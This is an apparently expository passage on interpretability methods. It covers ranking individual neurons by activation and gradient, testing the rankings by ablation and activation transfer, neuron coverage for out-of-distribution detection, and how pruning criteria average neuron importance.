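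*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) looks for neurons whose activations show that a model is hallucinating, or making up facts, in a medical answer. In four comparisons, random sets of neurons detected hallucination with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86, so a selected set that scored 0.85 might be no better than a random one. The paper also picked the top 50 neurons by two measures of activation, and the two lists shared only one to four neurons. Many different sets seem to carry the same information, so detecting hallucination from one set doesn't show that the model's answer depends on that set.

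Researchers should also use fresh examples to test anything they chose after seeing results, such as the value of *k*, the layers to include or the formula. If someone tries twelve settings on one prompt and reports the best, the result will probably look better than it would on a new prompt. It is fair to test the ranking itself by ablation on the same example, because a per-example score describes only that example.

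### Neurons that every answer needs

A large fall in the target can also come from breaking the model. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) ranks neurons in vision-language models, which take images and text, by a weighted combination of activation size and gradient size. Masking the top-ranked neurons made the models produce meaningless text whatever the input. An ablation like this would lower the logit of "Austin", but it would also ruin every other answer.

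A test of whether the selected neurons control one answer therefore has to include other prompts. If the neurons are specific to the Dallas question, the model should still answer unrelated questions normally without them. On the Dallas question itself, a wrong but sensible answer such as "Houston" would be better evidence of control than gibberish.

The ranking whose top neurons do the most general damage when masked may not be the best one for a single example. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) masked neurons in three models with 70 billion parameters and measured perplexity. Masking the neurons with the largest activations did moderate damage, while masking those with the largest gradients did limited damage that soon levelled off. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by contrast, gradients alone explained more than twice as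 many prompts as activations alone.

The different goals may explain this. A neuron like C, with a large activation on every input, can matter for all text, whereas a gradient changes with the input. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* similarly says that gradient size reflects importance for specific inputs and doesn't generalise across contexts. That is a weakness when looking for neurons that the whole model depends on, but a per-example score is meant to be specific to its input.

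Older evidence also suggests that distinctive activity is a poor guide to control. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes ablations in image networks, where most neurons had little effect on accuracy. How selectively a neuron responded to one class, such as dogs, did not correlate strongly with the damage from removing it. A neuron that responds only to dogs could therefore have a large deviation on every photograph of a dog and still, like neuron B, have little effect.

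### Bible verses and the number 9.11

Monitor, which Transluce released in October 2024, gives two separate rankings of neurons for a given prompt. One divides each neuron's activation by that neuron's 99.999th percentile to find neurons that are unusually active. The other multiplies the activation by the gradient to find neurons that influenced a chosen output token.

In Transluce's best-known example, a language model may answer 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Transluce found neurons related to Bible verses that seemed to contribute to this error, perhaps because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Setting 500 of these neurons to zero raised the model's accuracy over 1,280 queries from 55% to 76%. For a combined set of neurons, Transluce's page gives the accuracy as 79% in one place and 77% in another.

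The rise from 55% to 76% is far too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error with 1,280 queries is about 1.4 percentage points. It is also hard to explain as general damage, because disrupting the model at random would tend to push its accuracy toward 50%, the rate for guessing between two numbers. The benefit of the combined set is less clear, because it is 1 or 3 points depending on which figure is right.

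However, Transluce chose the 500 neurons by their descriptions, not by either ranking, so the experiment doesn't test the scores directly. A direct test would be to zero the 500 neurons with the highest attributions toward the wrong answer, then compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy after zeroing 500 Bible-verse neurons and, separately, 500 random ones.

### From Austin to Sacramento

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a blog post about a project that took roughly 20 hours, tests a combined score more directly. It uses Gemma-2-2B, which has 239,616 MLP neurons, and two prompts: "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with "San Francisco" in place of "Dallas". The score is the prompt difference times the gradient on the Dallas prompt. The target is the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin".

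The score therefore estimates how far a neuron would move the model toward "Sacramento" if it behaved as it does on the San Francisco prompt. To check this, the author ran the Dallas prompt again and added the activation differences to the selected neurons. An advantage of testing transfer instead of removal is that success requires a particular new answer, which random damage is unlikely to produce.

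The first successful experiment changed neurons in layer 19 only. It narrowed the gap by which "Sacramento" trailed "Austin" from 6.15 logits to 0.43, and raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4%. The shift predicted from the scores was 7.70 logits, about 35% more than the actual 5.71. The post's summary attributes the whole shift to neuron 270 alone, but according to the detailed account, that neuron accounted for roughly 70–80% of the predicted effect.

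Changing neurons in several layers put "Sacramento" ahead in 9 of 12 runs. Five neurons were enough when the author chose them from layers 18 to 25 and changed them only at the last token. Changing neurons in layers 0 to 8 had almost no effect, and changing those in layers 9 to 17 moved the answer only partway toward "Sacramento". The predictions were close for small sets of neurons but too high for larger ones.

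In the author's control experiments, random neurons had almost no effect, and reversing the sign of the differences reversed the shift in all 12 runs. Using differences from the wrong source prompt weakened the shift only moderately. The author suggests that some of the neurons represent the general relation between a place and its state capital, in which case part of the effect would not be specific to San Francisco.

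Neurons lower in the ranking can also affect the output. Neuron 3428 in layer 18 was not a top contributor to "Austin", but ablating it reduced Austin's lead over "Dallas" by 0.13 to 0.14 logits. The same ablation increased Austin's lead over "Sacramento", so the effect again depends on the choice of target.

The widest gap between selected and random neurons comes from another pair of prompts, where the model repeated the question on one and started to answer it on the other. Transferring the differences for the top 100 neurons moved the target by 11.06 logits, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. Making the changes at the wrong token moved it by 0.75.

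A commenter objected that this should be unsurprising, since one would expect to find a small set of neurons with a large effect even if neurons were random, especially after sorting by gradient.

A rough calculation supports the commenter. Suppose the effects of all 239,616 neurons were independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, so that no neuron had a special role. The 100 largest effects would average about 3.6*s* and add up to about 360*s*, while the effects of 100 random neurons would typically add up to about 10*s* in either direction. The selected set would therefore have about 36 times the effect of a random one. The post reports a ratio of 221, but that ratio is very unstable because its denominator, 0.05, is so close to zero.

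The comparison shows that the gradient remains a useful guide when a hundred neurons change at once, but not that the selected neurons have an unusual role in the network.

The author replied that the neurons were ranked by the product of difference and gradient, not by gradient alone. Many neurons with high gradients barely differed between the prompts, many with large differences had tiny gradients, and neither group transferred the answer. This is a good reason to use the product, but the result was partly guaranteed, because adding a tiny difference to a neuron can't change much. A more informative test would transfer the 100 neurons with the largest gradients, then the 100 with the largest differences, and compare both shifts with 11.06.

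The author also replied that the top-ranked neurons were easier to read. Their peak activations averaged 7.95 standard deviations, compared with 4.13 for all neurons. These z-scores compare a token with others in the same prompt, not with a population of texts, so they don't show that the activations were unusual for those neurons. They also depend on prompt length, because an ordinary z-score among *n* tokens can't exceed √(n − 1). That limit is about 2.8 for the nine-token Dallas prompt, so the averages must come from longer prompts or a different formula.

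### Keeping a few neurons and ablating the rest

Removing the top-ranked neurons tests whether an answer needs them. It doesn't test whether they are enough to produce it. Arora and colleagues test both. They call the selected set a circuit and use mean ablation to measure two quantities:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

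Here *m* is the average target over a set of examples. The researchers compute m(circuit) by ablating every neuron outside the circuit, and m(rest) by ablating only the circuit. They ablate no neurons for m(full) and all neurons for m(none).

Suppose the target is 4.0 in the full model and 0.5 with every neuron ablated. If it is 3.65 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9. If it is 0.85 with only the neurons outside the circuit intact, the completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. This completeness is different from the completeness of conductance.

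The saturated pair from earlier, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a1 − a2), shows why both measures are necessary. When both activations are 1 and the baseline is 0, a circuit containing only the first neuron has a perfect faithfulness of 1, because that neuron alone keeps *y* at 1. But its completeness is also 1, the worst value, because the second neuron keeps *y* at 1 when the first is set to 0.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out neurons that oppose the answer. Because both measures use averages, they can hide failures on individual examples. If a circuit doubled the target's normal value on one sentence and reduced it to the fully ablated value on another, its faithfulness could still be 1.

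Arora and colleagues measured both quantities for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four kinds of sentence opening, from "The parents" to longer ones such as "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind, they averaged the neurons' scores over 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts, then tested the highest-scoring neurons on 40 new pairs.

With scores from RelP, which changes the backward pass, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The earlier figure of about 100 comes from the paper's abstract. Both are tiny fractions of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons per token. Integrated gradients needed more neurons than RelP, and ten backward passes instead of RelP's one.

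The 200 neurons in the circuit are enough to choose between singular and plural, but not to produce a verb on their own. The prompts share a few templates, so if the means come from similar prompts, the ablated neurons still supply whatever those prompts have in common, including the information that a verb should come next. The attention blocks also keep working.

Agreement also involves different neurons at different places in the sentence. In prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the last few layers at "cars", just before the verb, and the top score there is 0.516. At "secretaries", the noun that determines the verb, the important neurons are mostly in middle layers and the top score is 0.151. A short list of top-scoring neurons would consist mainly of those that help output the verb and could miss those that detect whether the subject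 is plural.

The main agreement tests compare attribution methods and kinds of unit, but not random sets of neurons. Arora and colleagues include a random ranking in a separate benchmark, which covers larger parts of the model (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). The benchmark score is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. The random ranking scored 0.74 and RelP scored 0.08.

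Attribution patching with ordinary gradients also scored 0.08, which is surprising because ordinary gradients had almost no correlation with the effects of GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks. RelP's advantage may depend on the model, or on whether researchers score whole blocks or, as in this benchmark, the connections between components.

### Neurons compared with learned features

Many researchers avoid neurons because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. They often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead, a separate network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large set. They hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, so that a behavior involves fewer features than neurons.

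In the agreement tests, SAE features produced somewhat smaller circuits than neurons when Arora and colleagues ranked both with integrated gradients. Ranking with RelP instead closed this gap for SAEs trained on MLP outputs. Neurons also remained competitive with SAE features in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the smaller model, using an SAE with about four times as many features made little difference.

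The count may even favor the SAEs slightly. The part of a model's activity that an SAE fails to reproduce is called the error term. The tests allowed this term into a circuit as a single unit if its score was high enough, although it is a whole vector that could contain a lot of information. Neurons have no error term because they are part of the original model. Still, subject-verb agreement is a simple, well-defined behavior, and the comparison could turn out differently for behaviors that involve more abstract concepts.

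### Steering the Dallas answer

The agreement circuits average scores over many prompts. Arora and colleagues also traced circuits for individual prompts, using 50 questions about state capitals, including the one about Dallas. For each question, they kept neurons that scored at least 0.5% of the target, which was the sum of the five highest logits. If those logits added up to 80, a neuron would need a score of at least 0.4.

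This left 257 neurons on the Dallas question. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4.

All of the six groups except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. This is good evidence that the group has a specific role, because the model still answered with a capital.

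However, the researchers chose a factor for each group separately, and a factor of −4 changes an activation by five times its original size. The results therefore show that these neurons can steer the answer, but not how much they contribute without intervention or what the other 234 neurons do. Ablating the 23 neurons and the other 234 separately would show how much of the answer depends on the neurons that people found easy to describe.

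Another test scaled the activation of one neuron from the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had apparently still identified the state containing the city but did not produce that state's capital. The effect appeared across many questions, so it is unlikely to be specific to the Dallas prompt.

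### Nine ways to choose neurons

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, compare a wider range of rankings, using two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They ranked neurons on 7,000 images, masked the top 1% and measured the fall in performance on 3,000 other images. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy on questions about images:

| Method | What it uses to rank neurons | LLaVA | Qwen |
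|---|---|---|---|
| HONES | Contributions that depend on important attention heads | 27.30% | 36.50% |
| QRNCA | Gradients | 20.80% | 24.50% |
| Group patching | Effects of replacing activations in groups | 18.00% | 20.05% |
| LLM-Knowledge | Contributions to the prediction | 16.50% | 19.40% |
| Activation probability | How often a neuron is active | 11.33% | 5.00% |
| Direct logit attribution | Direct contribution to the answer's logit | 7.40% | 9.80% |
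| Mean activation | Average activation | 6.82% | 22.05% |
| Activation entropy | Entropy of activation probabilities | 3.20% | −2.36% |
| Random | Nothing | 0.85% | 2.45% |

LLaVA normally answers 65.2% of the questions correctly, so a relative fall of 27.30% would leave it at about 47%. Masking the random set would leave it at about 65%. Masking a random 1% of neurons therefore does little harm, and most of the rankings find neurons that matter.

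The gradient-based method came second on both models. Rankings based only on activations were less reliable. Mean activation came close to the gradient-based method on Qwen but did much worse on LLaVA, and masking the neurons chosen by activation entropy slightly improved Qwen's accuracy.

Wang and colleagues' method, HONES, scores neurons without gradients. It first replaces each attention head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, and finds the heads whose replacement harms performance most. It then replaces each of these heads again and measures how much every neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer shrinks. A neuron whose contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.3 scores 0.5 for that head. The final score is a weighted average over heads and examples.

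The attention heads account for most of the method's success. Without them, the relative fall was only 10.20% on LLaVA and 11.00% on Qwen, not much more than for direct logit attribution. The gradient-based method also beat direct attribution, perhaps partly because a gradient includes what later layers do with a neuron's output, which direct attribution ignores.

Wang and colleagues also compared some of the methods on three other tasks: reading text in images, writing captions and matching images to text. The results for reading text are doubtful because each of the three activation-based methods has exactly the same figures for LLaVA as for Qwen, which is very unlikely for two different models and suggests a copying error. HONES still did best on captions and matching.

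These rankings are for whole tasks, so they don't test how well a score explains one answer. The neurons whose loss did the most damage were also often important for several tasks, particularly those used for both question answering and another task. Some of the fall in accuracy may therefore come from losing neurons needed for many kinds of answers.

A second experiment avoids this problem by trying to improve the models instead of damaging them. Wang and colleagues took the most influential group of neurons for each task and learned a multiplier for each neuron in that group, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Accuracy on questions about images rose from 65.2% to 67.3% on LLaVA and from 67.5% to 69.1% on Qwen. Learning multipliers for randomly chosen neurons raised it by only 0.1 points on each model.

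## Scoring a whole input by how typical its neurons are

An image classifier with ten classes of animals and vehicles assigns one of those classes even to a picture of a handwritten digit. Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify such inputs, which differ from the training data, so that nobody relies on the classifier's answers for them. To detect them, Liu, Tian and colleagues (*Neuron Activation Coverage*, 2023) multiply each neuron's activation by a gradient and check how often training images gave a similar product. They then average the results into one score for the whole image.

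Neuron activation coverage (NAC), like standardised attributions, compares a product with its usual values. However, NAC uses a histogram instead of a z-score, and it scores the whole input rather than ranking its neurons.

### A target that needs no label

The gradient needs a target that makes sense for every image, including those that belong to none of the classes. Liu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They compare the predicted probabilities *p* with a uniform vector *u*, which gives each of the *C* classes a probability of 1/C:

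D = Σ u_i log(u_i / p_i)

This is 0 when the model gives all classes the same probability, and it grows as the prediction becomes more confident. Writing the probabilities in terms of the logits *s_i* gives

D = log Σ e^(s_i) − (average of the s_i) − log C

The derivative of the first term with respect to logit *i* is p_i, and the derivative of the average is 1/C, so the gradient at the logits is p − u. For three classes with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, this gradient is (0.367, −0.133, −0.233).

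By the chain rule, a neuron's gradient is the sum of (p_i − u_i) × g_i, where *g_i* is its gradient for logit *i*. As the probability of one class approaches 1, this sum approaches the gradient of that class's logit minus the average logit gradient over all classes. The neuron's gradient therefore does not shrink toward 0 as the model becomes confident, unlike the gradient of a log-probability. If the prediction is uniform, every neuron's gradient is 0, however active the neuron is.

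Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and its gradients for the three logits are 0.03, −0.01 and 0.01. Its KL gradient is 0.011 + 0.0013 − 0.0023 = 0.01, and multiplying this by the activation gives 0.02.

### One neuron and five bins

A sigmoid turns the product into a "state" between 0 and 1:

state = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × a × g))

The steepness α is a setting. With α = 100, the example neuron's state is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88. Suppose its states on 1,000 training images fall into five bins as follows:

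| State | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 10 | 190 | 600 | 180 | 20 |
| Density | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Coverage score, r = 0.25 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

The density is the share of images in a bin divided by the bin's width, which is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1 for the last bin. The coverage score is min(density, r) / r, where the cap *r* is the density at which a state counts as fully covered. A cap of 0.25 corresponds to 50 images, so the score equals min(count / 50, 1), which is 20 / 50 = 0.4 for the last bin. Without the cap, a state in the middle bin would score 12, as much as thirty neurons with states in the last bin combined.

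NAC averages the coverage scores of all neurons in each chosen layer and adds up these averages. If the total is below a threshold, the image counts as out-of-distribution.

The histogram can detect unusual values that other measures miss. If the gradient were steady, an activation of 0 in the earlier neuron with peaks at −2 and 2 would fall in a nearly empty bin. When neuron S is silent, its product is 0 instead of the usual −3, so its coverage score would be low.

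The sigmoid also sets a minimum size for the effects that matter. With α = 100 and five bins, every product between −0.004 and 0.004 falls in the middle bin. A neuron whose products never leave that range gets the same score on every image, even when its activation is extreme.

The choice of α therefore matters a lot. At α = 1, the example neuron's state would be 0.505, in the fullest bin. At α = 1,000, nearly all positive products would fall in the last bin. In a test on one block of layers, Liu and colleagues found that detection was best at α = 100 and little better than guessing at α = 1,000. They tuned α, the number of bins and the count needed for full coverage separately for each layer, using validation images that included unfamiliar ones. The α they chose ranged from 0.001 to 3,000 across layers and networks.

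The required count also has to fit the amount of data. Liu and colleagues built their CIFAR histograms from 1,000 training images, 2% of the total. In *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) found that NAC did worse on CIFAR-10 with all the training images than with 1% of them. They changed only the amount of data, and keeping the same required count may explain the result. With 50,000 images, the example's last bin would hold about 1,000, far more than the required 50, and its score would rise from 0.4 to 1. Raising the required count to 2,500 would bring the score back to 0.4.

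### Tests on unfamiliar images

Liu and colleagues followed the rules of *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard benchmark for out-of-distribution detection. They used classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The unfamiliar images were handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures, and photographs of scenes (Places365).

The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one, as a percentage. The rival method ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far a layer's activations lie from the directions in which they normally vary.

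| Unfamiliar images | NAC, CIFAR-10 | ViM, CIFAR-10 | NAC, CIFAR-100 | ViM, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.86 | 94.76 | 93.15 | 81.89 |
| SVHN | 96.05 | 94.50 | 92.40 | 83.14 |
| Textures | 95.64 | 95.15 | 89.32 | 85.91 |
| Places365 | 91.85 | 89.49 | 73.05 | 75.85 |
| Average | 94.60 | 93.48 | 86.98 | 81.70 |

NAC had the best average on both benchmarks. But on Places365 with CIFAR-100, nine of the twelve other methods in the main comparison scored higher, the best at 83.40.

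Liu and colleagues suggest that neurons behave less stably in a less accurate classifier. The CIFAR-100 classifier is 77% accurate, compared with 95% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. But NAC averaged 95.29 on their ImageNet classifier, which is only 76% accurate, so low accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

The choice of layers may matter more. With only the last block of layers, NAC scored 93.21 on CIFAR-10 but 58.37 on CIFAR-100. Adding the previous block raised the CIFAR-100 score to 85.25. Earlier layers tend to reflect an image's style more than its subject. Digits look very different from CIFAR-100's photographs, but Places365 also consists of photographs, so a score based on style would be poor at separating Places365 from CIFAR-100.

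On ImageNet, NAC led because it worked on two kinds of network. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the ASH method did slightly better, averaging 95.74 over the three test sets. With a vision transformer, NAC averaged 93.16 and ASH only 51.55. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) explain how such failures can arise in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. One version of ASH rescales activations by a ratio of sums, which assumes that activations are never negative. This assumption is often false in modern networks.

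### What the gradient adds

Liu and colleagues also built the histograms from parts of the product, using the last block of ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Quantity in the histogram | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activation | 89.42 |
| Logit gradients | 64.13 |
| p − u | 80.96 |
| Activation × logit gradients | 88.9 |
| Activation × (p − u) | 89.47 |
| KL gradient, which combines logit gradients and p − u | 87.85 |
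| Activation × KL gradient | 94.57 |

Multiplying the activation by the KL gradient roughly halved the chance of ranking a pair of images in the wrong order, from 10.6% to 5.4%. Multiplying it by the logit gradients without p − u didn't help, perhaps because the predicted class then gets no extra weight. This is good evidence that activation and gradient together carry information that neither has alone, although the test scored whole images rather than single neurons.

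### Why the average can't explain an answer

The last block of ResNet-18, the network used for CIFAR, has 512 neurons. If 511 of them have a coverage score of 1 and one has a score of 0, the average is 0.998. A single neuron could therefore change the prediction while barely affecting the average. Two images can also have the same average because of entirely different neurons.

Sorting the scores from lowest to highest instead of averaging them would rank neurons by how unusual their states are. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 training images show dogs, and one neuron strongly raises the "dog" logit on all of them, with a state of about 0.95. On a new photograph of a dog, its state is again 0.95. At least 100 training images share that bin, so the neuron gets a score of 1 and ends up at the bottom of the list, even though the answer may depend on it.

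The scores also lose information needed to rank neurons. All neurons in well-filled bins tie at 1, and all those in empty bins tie at 0. With α = 100, a product of 0.05 and a product of 0.5 both give states above 0.99, although the estimated effects differ tenfold. A neuron that supports the prediction can have the same score as one that opposes it.

A more useful list would rank neurons by the size of the product and show the coverage score beside it. For a neuron with a large product, a low score would indicate a strong effect that is rare for that neuron, and a high score would indicate a common one. Ablation would still have to confirm both interpretations, because the detection tests evaluate only the combined score.

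An unusual input doesn't necessarily get a wrong answer, either. *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation* (Franke, Förster and colleagues, 2026) adapted NAC to networks that predict numbers by replacing the KL divergence with the distance between the prediction and the average output. It compared NAC with two common ways of estimating uncertainty on ten datasets. Of the three methods, NAC's scores correlated best with whether an input was artificially shifted on six datasets. But on seven datasets, they correlated least with the size of the prediction error on familiar data.

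NAC can also miss unusual combinations of activations, because each histogram covers only one neuron. Suppose two neurons are each highly active on half of the training images, but never on the same image. An image that strongly activates both would still get a score of 1 for each neuron.

### Later detectors

Canevaro and colleagues faced the same problem with a detector that also treats each value separately. It uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a flexible curve for each input value instead of using a fixed activation function. Training changes a curve only near values that occur in the training data. The detector compares the trained curves with untrained copies at each input value, and a small difference suggests that the value is unfamiliar.

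To capture combinations, they divided the training data into clusters and trained a separate KAN on each. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 46.08 with one cluster to 94.12 with ten. They also compared the detector directly with NAC:

| Benchmark | NAC | KAN detector |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.37 | 94.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.36 | 83.44 |
| ImageNet-200, full-spectrum | 60.05 | 71.46 |
| ImageNet-1K, full-spectrum | 76.28 | 78.52 |

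The CIFAR averages are lower than NAC's original ones because they include unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data. On these images, NAC scored 75.94 with CIFAR-100, while GEN, which uses only the predicted probabilities, scored 81.31. This fits the weak result on Places365. The full-spectrum tests require a detector to accept altered versions of familiar images, such as corrupted photographs. These may be hard for NAC because blurring a photograph of a dog can produce unusual neuron states without changing what the photograph shows.

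*NERO* (Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the detail that NAC averages away. It gives every neuron in the layer before the output a relevance score and compares the whole pattern of scores with the average pattern for each class. A neuron's relevance is its share of each class's output, multiplied by that output and summed over the classes. If the outputs are logits, the output cancels, leaving the neuron's activation times the sum of its output weights. That sum is the same for every image, so the score would not single out the neurons behind the predicted class. Chhetri and colleagues tested the method on endoscopy images, without comparing it with NAC, and illustrated the results with the four most relevant channels for each class.

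*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) compares an input's SAE features from several layers with their average for the predicted class. A vision-language model labels each feature from the 25 training images that activate it most, so a person can read which concepts were present or missing. The paper doesn't test NAC, but both methods have results on the same three ImageNet test sets. The SAE method averages 94.9 to NAC's 93.2 with a vision transformer, and 92.4 to NAC's 95.3 with ResNet-50. The comparison is reasonable because ViM and other rival methods that appear in both papers have scores within two points of each other across the papers. Because the SAE method uses no gradient, its features describe what was unusual about an image, not what the prediction depended on.

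*Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) comes closest to ranking neurons for a single input. Its detector finds the 5% of neurons in a layer with the largest gradients for the predicted logit, sets them to zero, and scores the image using an estimate of the new logits. The idea is that the network's confidence on an unfamiliar image often depends on a few neurons, so removing them lowers it sharply. The method reached an AUROC of 98.02 on CIFAR-10 and 93.62 on CIFAR-100, but with a different network and test images from NAC's.

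The ranking ignores activation. If the layer feeds directly into the logits, the gradients are fixed weights, so all images with the same predicted class get the same list of neurons. Some of those neurons may already be at zero, and removing them changes nothing. The estimate of the new logits does use activation times gradient. Ranking by that product instead would select the neurons with the largest estimated effects on each image.

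## Why pruning criteria rank neurons differently

Pruning permanently deletes parts of a network to make it smaller. Those parts are then missing for every input, so a pruning criterion is used to find neurons the network can do without on all inputs. It combines each neuron's effects on thousands of inputs into one number, whereas a per-example score measures a neuron's importance for one input. The two kinds of score can therefore rank neurons in opposite orders, even though both often start from the same product, activation times gradient.

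*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) notes that the image network VGG-16 has 4,224 filters, and so 2^4224 subsets of filters, which is too many to test. The paper's method instead scores each filter, deletes those with the lowest scores, retrains the network briefly and repeats. Retraining lets the remaining filters take over some of the lost work. That makes sense for pruning, but someone explaining an answer wants to know what a neuron did in the model as it stands, not whether the model could learn to replace it.

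### What the main criteria measure

Pruning by weight magnitude, the simplest criterion, deletes the weights closest to zero. It needs no data, but it ignores the size of the inputs the weights multiply. Suppose a unit computes 0.1 × x1 + 1 × x2, where x1 is usually around 50 and x2 around 1. The terms are then about 5 and 1, so deleting the smaller weight, 0.1, removes most of the output.

This happens in practice because, in language models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few coordinates of the hidden state are about 100 times as large as the rest. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply the size of each weight θ by the norm of its input *x* over a sample of text:

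Wanda score = |θ| × √(Σ x²)

Deleting a weight θ with input x changes the unit's output by θx at each token. The squared changes add up to θ² × Σ x², which is the square of the Wanda score. Wanda therefore measures how much a deletion changes one layer's output, but not whether that change affects the model's answer.

Deleting half of LLaMA 7B's weights by magnitude lowered its average accuracy on seven question-answering tests from 60.0% to 46.9%. Deleting half with Wanda lowered it to 54.2%. LLaMA 65B started at 67.0% and fell to 62.7% with magnitude, but only to 66.7% with Wanda.

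Other criteria estimate the effect on the loss. The Taylor criterion of Molchanov and colleagues uses |a × g| with the loss as the target, averaged over examples. *SNIP*, by Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), scores single weights by θ × G, where *G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to θ. If the weight multiplies an input *x* and feeds a unit whose own gradient is *d*, then G = x × d and

θ × G = (θ × x) × d

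SNIP multiplies a contribution by a gradient, while Wanda uses only the contribution. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) notes that the Taylor criterion is SNIP applied to activations instead of weights.

| Criterion | Score | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight magnitude | Size of θ | No | No |
| Mean activation | Mean of a | Yes | No |
| Wanda | Size of θ × norm of x | Yes | No |
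| SNIP | Size of the mean of θ × G | Yes, inside G | Yes |
| Taylor | Mean of the size of a × g | Yes | Yes |

### A rare neuron and a steady one

This example uses two new neurons, R for "rare" and S for "steady", unrelated to the R and S in the earlier tables. A neuron's contribution here is how much the loss on an input would rise if the neuron were removed. R contributes 5 on one input in 1,000 and nothing on the others. S contributes 0.05 on every input.

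| Measure | R | S | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution | 0.005 | 0.05 | S, by 10 times |
| Mean squared contribution | 0.025 | 0.0025 | R, by 10 times |
| Contribution on the rare input | 5 | 0.05 | R, by 100 times |
| Contribution on any other input | 0 | 0.05 | S |

If only the average loss matters, R is the better neuron to delete, because deleting it raises the average loss a tenth as much as deleting S. But on the rare input, deleting R would raise the loss by 5, which divides the probability of the correct token by about 148. A probability of 0.9 would fall to 0.006, while deleting S would lower it to 0.86.

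The mean square ranks R higher because squaring gives large contributions extra weight. On a single input, the absolute value of a score and its square put the neurons in the same order, as Song, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Achieving Sparse Activation in Small Language Models*. The rankings differ only because the scores are averaged over inputs.

Even the size of the batches can reverse the ranking. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, estimate the squared change in loss, but they average the gradient over a batch of inputs before squaring. For independent inputs, the expected square of a batch average is

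mean² + variance / batch size

With batches of 256, the size used for ImageNet, R would score 0.000025 + 0.025 / 256, or about 0.00012. S would still score 0.0025, about 20 times as much. R ranks higher than S only in batches of ten inputs or fewer, although the formula squares the estimated change in loss for small and large batches alike.

Pruning can also exploit how steady S is. If S adds the same vector to the residual stream every time, an engineer can delete it and add that vector as a constant without any loss. *GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) discusses FLAP, a pruning method that scores units by how much they fluctuate and adds a constant to compensate for the deleted ones. This resembles using the population mean as the baseline in a per-example score. With either method, S scores zero and R scores high on the input where it is active.

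### Contributions that cancel

If neuron T contributes +2 to the loss on half of all inputs and −2 on the other half, its mean contribution is 0, its mean absolute contribution is 2 and its mean squared contribution is 4. Deleting T would change the loss by 2 on every input but leave the average loss unchanged.

Training tends to make the positive and negative values of a × g cancel. A neuron adds *a* times its output vector *w* to the stream, so making *w* 1% longer changes the average loss by about 1% of the mean of a × g. Unless that mean is 0, slightly shortening or lengthening *w* would reduce the loss. At a minimum of the training loss, the mean is therefore 0 for every neuron, however important the neuron is.

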